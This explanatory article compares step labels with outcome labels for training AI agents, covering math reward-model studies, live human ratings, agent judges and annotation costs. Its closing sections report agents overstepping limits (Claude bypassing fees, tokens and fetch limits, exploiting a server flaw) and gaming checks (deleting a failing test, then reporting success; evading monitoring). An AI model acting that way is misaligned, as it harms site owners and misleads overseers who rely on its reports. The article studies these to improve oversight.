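A robot arm sorting blocks is close to the case that Jia and colleagues study. Only the current positions of the arm and blocks matter, many runs pass through similar positions, and the number of blocks sorted is a sum over steps. With enough varied recordings, the robot could learn a good deal about individual steps from outcome labels.

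Proofs, long calculations and database migrations are closer to Emadi's case. One wrong line can spoil everything that depends on it, and a weak agent rarely produces a flawless run. For these tasks, step labels, or at least checkpoints, can supply information that no realistic number of outcomes would provide.

It is harder to tell how well Jia and colleagues' guarantee applies to software agents. Strictly, a language model's situation is all the text so far, which almost never recurs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each action is one token, or small piece of text, covering the steps amounts to covering whole runs, so the guarantee becomes much weaker. A developer could treat two situations as the same whenever the files are identical, but the agent might have learned different things before reaching them.

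An agent that can undo mistakes in a software task doesn't need to get every step right. Reverting a bad edit returns the files to an earlier state, which improves coverage, but it also removes most of the evidence of the edit from the outcome. Outcome labels might teach such an agent to succeed without showing which edit caused the trouble. Step labels add most here when the developer cares about something besides success, such as wasted work or irreversible harm, as with the agent that passed its outcome check despite deleting weeks of unsaved experimental results.

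*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar boundary for AI judges. The judge writes out its reasoning before predicting whether an answer is right, and training rewards only the prediction. If the predictions are accurate and the result depends closely on the individual steps, the reasoning has to contain information about those steps. The reasoning need not contain that information if the judge can find a shortcut, or if the steps affect the result only loosely, as in a task where many mistakes are later repaired.

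### What wrong labels do to the comparison

Jia and colleagues compare outcomes with exact step rewards, and Emadi's main results assume accurate inspections. Human labels contain errors, so the theoretical advantage of step labels is a best case. The following calculations are illustrations, not results from either paper.

Suppose each step is truly good (+1) or bad (−1), and annotators flip a fraction *ε* of the labels at random. The flips shrink the average difference between good and bad steps to 1 − 2*ε* of its true size. Detecting a difference that much smaller takes more labels by a factor of about:

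1 ÷ (1 − 2*ε*)²

| Labels flipped at random | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

If random errors flipped 10% of labels, a project that needed 1,000 perfect labels would need about 1,560. That increase is small compared with the possible reduction in runs. If step labels reduced the number of runs 40-fold, random errors would have to flip about 42% of labels to cancel the benefit. The disagreement that Fan and colleagues measured would imply an error rate of only about 6% if it came entirely from independent flips between two labels.

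Random errors also make checkpoints slightly less useful. Emadi's correction for unreliable inspections implies that a 10% flip rate shortens a checkpoint's reach by about three steps when *η* is 0.85.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not a bias that all annotators share. Suppose the true average value of a kind of edit is −0.2, but every annotator rates it 0.3 too high. The average label will approach +0.1. With 100 labels, the random error in that average is about 0.1, so a developer might still suspect that the edit is harmful. With 10,000 labels, the random error is about 0.01, so the developer could be almost certain, wrongly, that the edit is helpful.

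Recognition delay can give step labels a shared bias, because every live annotator approves an edit whose damage isn't visible yet. Outcomes can also have a shared bias if the final tests are too weak to detect a common fault.

Suppose annotators label 39 of the lock's 40 switches correctly but all misjudge the same one. Their labels are 97.5% accurate, but an agent that follows them will never open the lock. After failing, the agent could try changing a single switch from the labelled combination on each attempt, and the outcomes would reveal the annotators' shared mistake within 40 attempts. Without the labels, it would have a trillion combinations to search.

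## Experiments that compare step labels with outcome labels

The first large experiments to compare step labels with outcome labels used mathematics problems. A program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working, so both kinds of label are easy to define. A written solution is much simpler than an agent's run, but these experiments are better controlled than most work on agents.

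### School mathematics in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a language model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step in the model's reasoning. In one such problem, the model correctly calculated that somebody uses 12 face masks in two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

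People supplied the step supervision in two ways. Some models learned to imitate full solutions written by people. For others, annotators compared a model's solution with a correct one and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels then helped choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem.

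| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitating written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators found, and the high end counts errors that either found.

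Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The ranges overlap substantially, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Final answers also required far less text, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of human step labels, and they differ by less than one percentage point on both measures. They don't fully isolate it, because the step-trained reward model started as a copy of the outcome-trained one and was therefore trained on both kinds of label.

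One reason for the small difference is that the outcome-trained reward model had largely learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a result that people like.

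### Harder mathematics in 2023

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose one solution from many. The step-trained model chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model chose correctly 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3% on the exam questions.

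These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the training solutions also differed. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many solutions to learn from, drawn at random. The annotators mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers, which the researchers chose because they expected them to be more informative. In a later test, choosing solutions in roughly this way made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

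For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and changed only the labels. Paying people to label every set would have cost too much, so they used the large step-trained reward model to label the solutions. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every set size.

This controlled result is evidence for step labels in general, but only indirect evidence for human ones, because a model did the labelling. People had trained that model, but unlike human annotators, it doesn't tire or change its standard halfway through.

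#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking final answers also gives a positive label to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Step labels could then outperform outcome labels because those labels were wrong, rather than because one label per solution carries too little information.

Lightman and colleagues separated these explanations by training some of the small reward models on the large reward model's verdict on each whole solution. These models did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, so faulty outcome labels explained part of the gap, but models trained on step labels did better than both. Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's verdicts the more relevant baseline because they think MATH overstates the problem of lucky answers, though they leave readers to decide.

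The right baseline for an agent depends on how easily incorrect work can pass its outcome check. A coding agent with weak tests can pass them with faulty code, much as a student can get the right answer by luck.

#### Nearly equal cost

Lightman and colleagues also used labels only up to the first mistake, partly so that the two methods would require similar amounts of annotation work. If no program can check the answer, an annotator has to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is right, and an annotator who finds one knows both that the solution is wrong and which step to mark.

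Suppose half of all solutions are wrong, and the first mistake in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. An outcome label then carries 1 bit of information. Locating the first mistake adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, for each wrong solution, so step labels would average about 2.7 bits per solution for the same amount of reading.

The argument is weaker for agents because they can recover from mistakes. Someone who finds the harmful edit at step 12 of the 40-step coding run still has to read on to learn that the agent repaired it and passed every test.

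### What outcome-based training changed

In its post about these results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI suggested that step supervision might make models both more capable and better aligned, but said nobody knew whether the results would extend beyond mathematics.

Developers then had great success rewarding outcomes alone. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) traces much of the interest in this approach to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards from fixed rules. Rules need fewer resources than a learned reward model, and they remove the risk that the model being trained will exploit a reward model's mistakes.

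Reinforcement learning with automated outcome checks gave step labels a much stronger competitor. Lightman and colleagues had used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and didn't train the model that wrote them. In training, a program can check millions of attempts for the price of the computing, so a project that pays for step labels has to show that they add something to those checks. Outcome rewards can still reinforce attempts that succeed by luck, though, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes.

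*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes several ways to score steps without asking people to label them. Math-Shepherd labels a step by its potential to lead to a correct answer, which software can estimate by restarting from that step many times. Other methods learn step scores directly from outcome labels. The paper's own method trains on probabilities from a language model and uses neither step labels nor outcome labels.

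The judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* learned to label steps from only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) summarises work by Setlur and colleagues, who rewarded each step by its calculated advantage and reported 8% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards and five to six times the efficiency. These results support scoring steps, but they don't show how well human annotators would do it.

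### Live ratings added to an outcome reward

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used 50 human trainers who knew nothing about the method beforehand. Ji and Chen later reused their ratings. The agents learned to bowl, find treasure in a maze, and chase an opponent through a maze. Each trainer hovered a mouse over a window, and the mouse's position gave a continuous rating of what the agent was doing. Trainers didn't have to choose between buttons, and the software got a rating for every step.

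The software assumes a constant reaction delay of two seconds for bowling and one second for the mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after trying the games themselves. The software moves each rating back by that amount and adds it to the game's own reward:

reward at each step = human rating + game reward

In the treasure game, the agent earns 10 for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step. If the software adds ratings between −1 and 1 directly to these rewards, a trainer who always gives the highest rating cancels the penalty for being slow. Before discounting, runs that find the treasure after 5 and 12 steps would total 5 and −2 without the ratings, but 10 each with them.

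While the trainer rates the agent, a neural network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the trainer stops, and the network supplies ratings for another ten minutes of training. The network can also learn the trainer's shifting standards, which is the problem that Pref-GUIDE addresses.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with agents trained only on the game reward and with an updated version of Deep TAMER trained only on the human ratings. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained on the game reward, and up to 50% higher than those trained with Deep TAMER. GUIDE also reached the game-reward agents' level in half the training time. GUIDE's average across all 50 trainers was still well ahead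 of both other methods.

Combining the signals worked better than using either one alone. Human ratings alone may have done worse than the game reward in the mazes, but Deep TAMER also does not use later ratings, which could explain its poor results.

Zhang and colleagues compared agents after equal training time, although each GUIDE agent needed ten minutes of a person's attention and agents trained on the game reward needed none. They also wrote a formula for the mazes that rewarded exploration and then closeness to the target. They treated it as an upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve because its feedback had no noise or delay. Where somebody can write such a formula, it may provide much of the benefit of frequent feedback without human raters.

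### Choosing among finished runs

Step labels can also help with best-of-N selection, which means choosing one of several finished runs. Fan and colleagues tested this on research questions from GAIA, with eight runs per question. AI models did all the scoring, and the human labels in *AgentProcessBench* were not used to choose runs.

Each model judged whether a run had succeeded and labelled its steps. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the software took the first run judged successful, when it took the run with the highest share of good steps, and when it used the step labels to choose among runs judged successful.

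| Judge | Outcome verdict | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Every judge scored higher with both signals than with the outcome verdict alone, but the percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the gains range from one question to eight. Taking the most common answer without a judge scored 49.1%, and a perfect judge would have scored 77.4%.

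The outcome verdict was also a fairly weak baseline. If a judge rated five of the eight runs as successful, the software picked the first of them. A judge that also reported its confidence in each verdict might have allowed a better choice without looking at individual steps.

The gains also depended on the labelling rule. When Fan and colleagues stopped carrying errors forward to dependent steps, the combined score fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini. Each score was then below what the same judge had achieved with outcome verdicts alone.

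The share of correct steps can be misleading by itself. A small Qwen model had the lowest success rate of the agents in the study but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 runs to reproduce the human labels, and its accuracy on 200 other runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This shows that human step labels can teach a model to label steps, but Fan and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would improve with that model as its judge.

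### Outcomes that people supply for free

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for cheap labels in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They used records of people's conversations with the agent OpenHands to train a critic, a model that predicts whether a coding agent's work will succeed. They divided these records into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's statement that it had finished.

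Their main outcome label was code survival:

code survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged code ÷ lines the segment contributed

If an agent wrote 200 lines and 150 were still there when the team accepted the change, survival is 0.75. This label comes from ordinary work, so nobody has to rate anything. But the researchers could calculate survival for only 4% of segments.

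To make use of the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little. These labels are more detailed than outcome labels but coarser than step labels, because each covers a whole segment. The critic learned to predict both the features and code survival.

The researchers then had critics choose among eight attempts at each of 148 programming tasks. Every task had at least one successful attempt and one failed attempt.

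| How the software chose an attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained only on benchmark runs | 45.6% |
| Critic trained with code survival | 63.6% |
| Critic trained with code survival and o3's labels | 73.8% |

A small number of free outcome labels helped, and dense labels from o3 helped more. The critic without o3's labels was also less dependable. When it chose among four attempts, it beat random choice by 7 points on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The critic with o3's labels beat random choice on both.

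Outcome labels alone did better in other tests. When the software accepted the first attempt that scored above a fixed threshold, the critic trained only on code survival beat random choice by 19.1 points and needed 1.76 attempts on average. The critic trained on o3's labels as well had a similar gain of 17.7 points and needed 1.35 attempts.

Selecting training data by outcome also worked best. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a coding model on equal numbers of segments chosen in different ways. The original model solved 46.6% of 500 tasks. The figure was 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments the critic chose, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived in full.

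Outcome labels that need no annotation still have limits, since code may survive only because nobody has noticed its fault. The results also depended on technical choices. When the researchers trained the critic to predict the exact survival fraction instead of a yes or no, its choices fell back to 45.6%, well below random.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

Several studies of agents report gains from step rewards, but studies that spend the same human time on step labels and outcome labels are hard to find. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a process reward model called DataPRM scored a data-analysis agent's steps during reinforcement learning. The agent reached 78.7% and 64.8% on two tests and beat a version trained only on outcomes. With outcome rewards, the agent's choices became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while the agent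 trained with step rewards kept improving. The result is encouraging for automatic step scoring, but the experiment didn't compare step and outcome labels that took people the same time to produce.

The table shows who or what judged the steps in each experiment.

| Study | Judge of the steps | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, reward models | People | Automatic answer checks | Slightly fewer errors |
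| Lightman and colleagues, large models | People | Automatic answer checks on different solutions | Clearly better |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | A model trained on human labels | Verdicts on the same solutions | Better at every size |
| Setlur and colleagues | Calculated advantages | Outcome rewards | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues (*GUIDE*) | People, then a model of them | Game reward alone | Better in two games of three |
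| Fan and colleagues, best of eight | Models | The same models' outcome verdicts | Better by one to eight questions |
| Wang and colleagues (the critic) | A model, once per segment | Code survival alone | Better at choosing runs |
| *Rewarding the Scientific Process* | A reward model | Outcome rewards | Better |

People judged the steps in only three of these comparisons, two in mathematics and one in short games. None involved an agent that uses software tools.

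A fair test would give both methods the same number of annotator hours. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours, and an annotator needs 15 minutes to decide whether a run succeeded or 40 minutes to label its steps. The team could collect 4,000 outcome labels or label the steps of 1,500 runs. For the two methods to be equally useful, each step-labelled run would have to be as useful as about 2.7 outcome labels. Theory suggests this is easily possible when errors are permanent and successes are rare, but it doesn't give a figure for real annotators.

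If a program can already check outcomes, it may be better to compare step labeling with spending the same 1,000 hours on improving the program. People could write tests for the shared helper function, for instance, which would catch the same harmful edit in every later run. The final comparison should also use checks that neither group trained on, including checks for harmful methods. Otherwise, an agent trained on outcomes could win by cheating on its tests.

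### Harms that a success label leaves out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions. It obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

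Suppose the task was to find the data behind the fee. If the outcome label recorded only whether the agent had found it, the run would count as a success, and training on that label would make the workaround more likely. A step rater could object to the request that avoided the fee, but only if they knew about the restriction, because an ordinary-looking shortened link might not seem suspicious.

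Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That prevents this kind of harm during tests without relying on anyone to notice it.

Agents can also make a failure look like a success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. One agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted them all. A label based on the agent's report would have been wrong, and running the remaining tests wouldn't have exposed the deletion. The agent's written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so someone reading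 the steps could have caught it.

### Good routes that look wrong

Step raters make the opposite mistake when they reward work for looking sensible. They may mark down a sound but unfamiliar method, or approve of a careful plan that can't succeed. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where anyone can compare finished layouts by size and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. MONA gives up some unfamiliar strategies for the sake of safety, which may not be worthwhile for developers who only want better performance.

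Adding step ratings to an outcome reward may not solve the problem. In this invented example, an agent can take three routes to the same goal. Its reward is its chance of success plus a weight times the average rating of its steps.

| Route | Chance of success | Average rating | Reward at weight 0.2 | Reward at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Sound but unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
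| Shortcut around a restriction | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

The developer wants the agent to take the unfamiliar route, which beats the familiar one only if the weight is below 0.4 and beats the shortcut only if the weight is above 0.5. No weight works, because a single rating has to express both "I wouldn't have done it this way" and "this isn't allowed".

Asking about those separately would help. If annotators marked only forbidden steps, and each run's score were its chance of success minus 0.2 if it contained one, the shortcut would score 0.75, below the unfamiliar route's 0.80.
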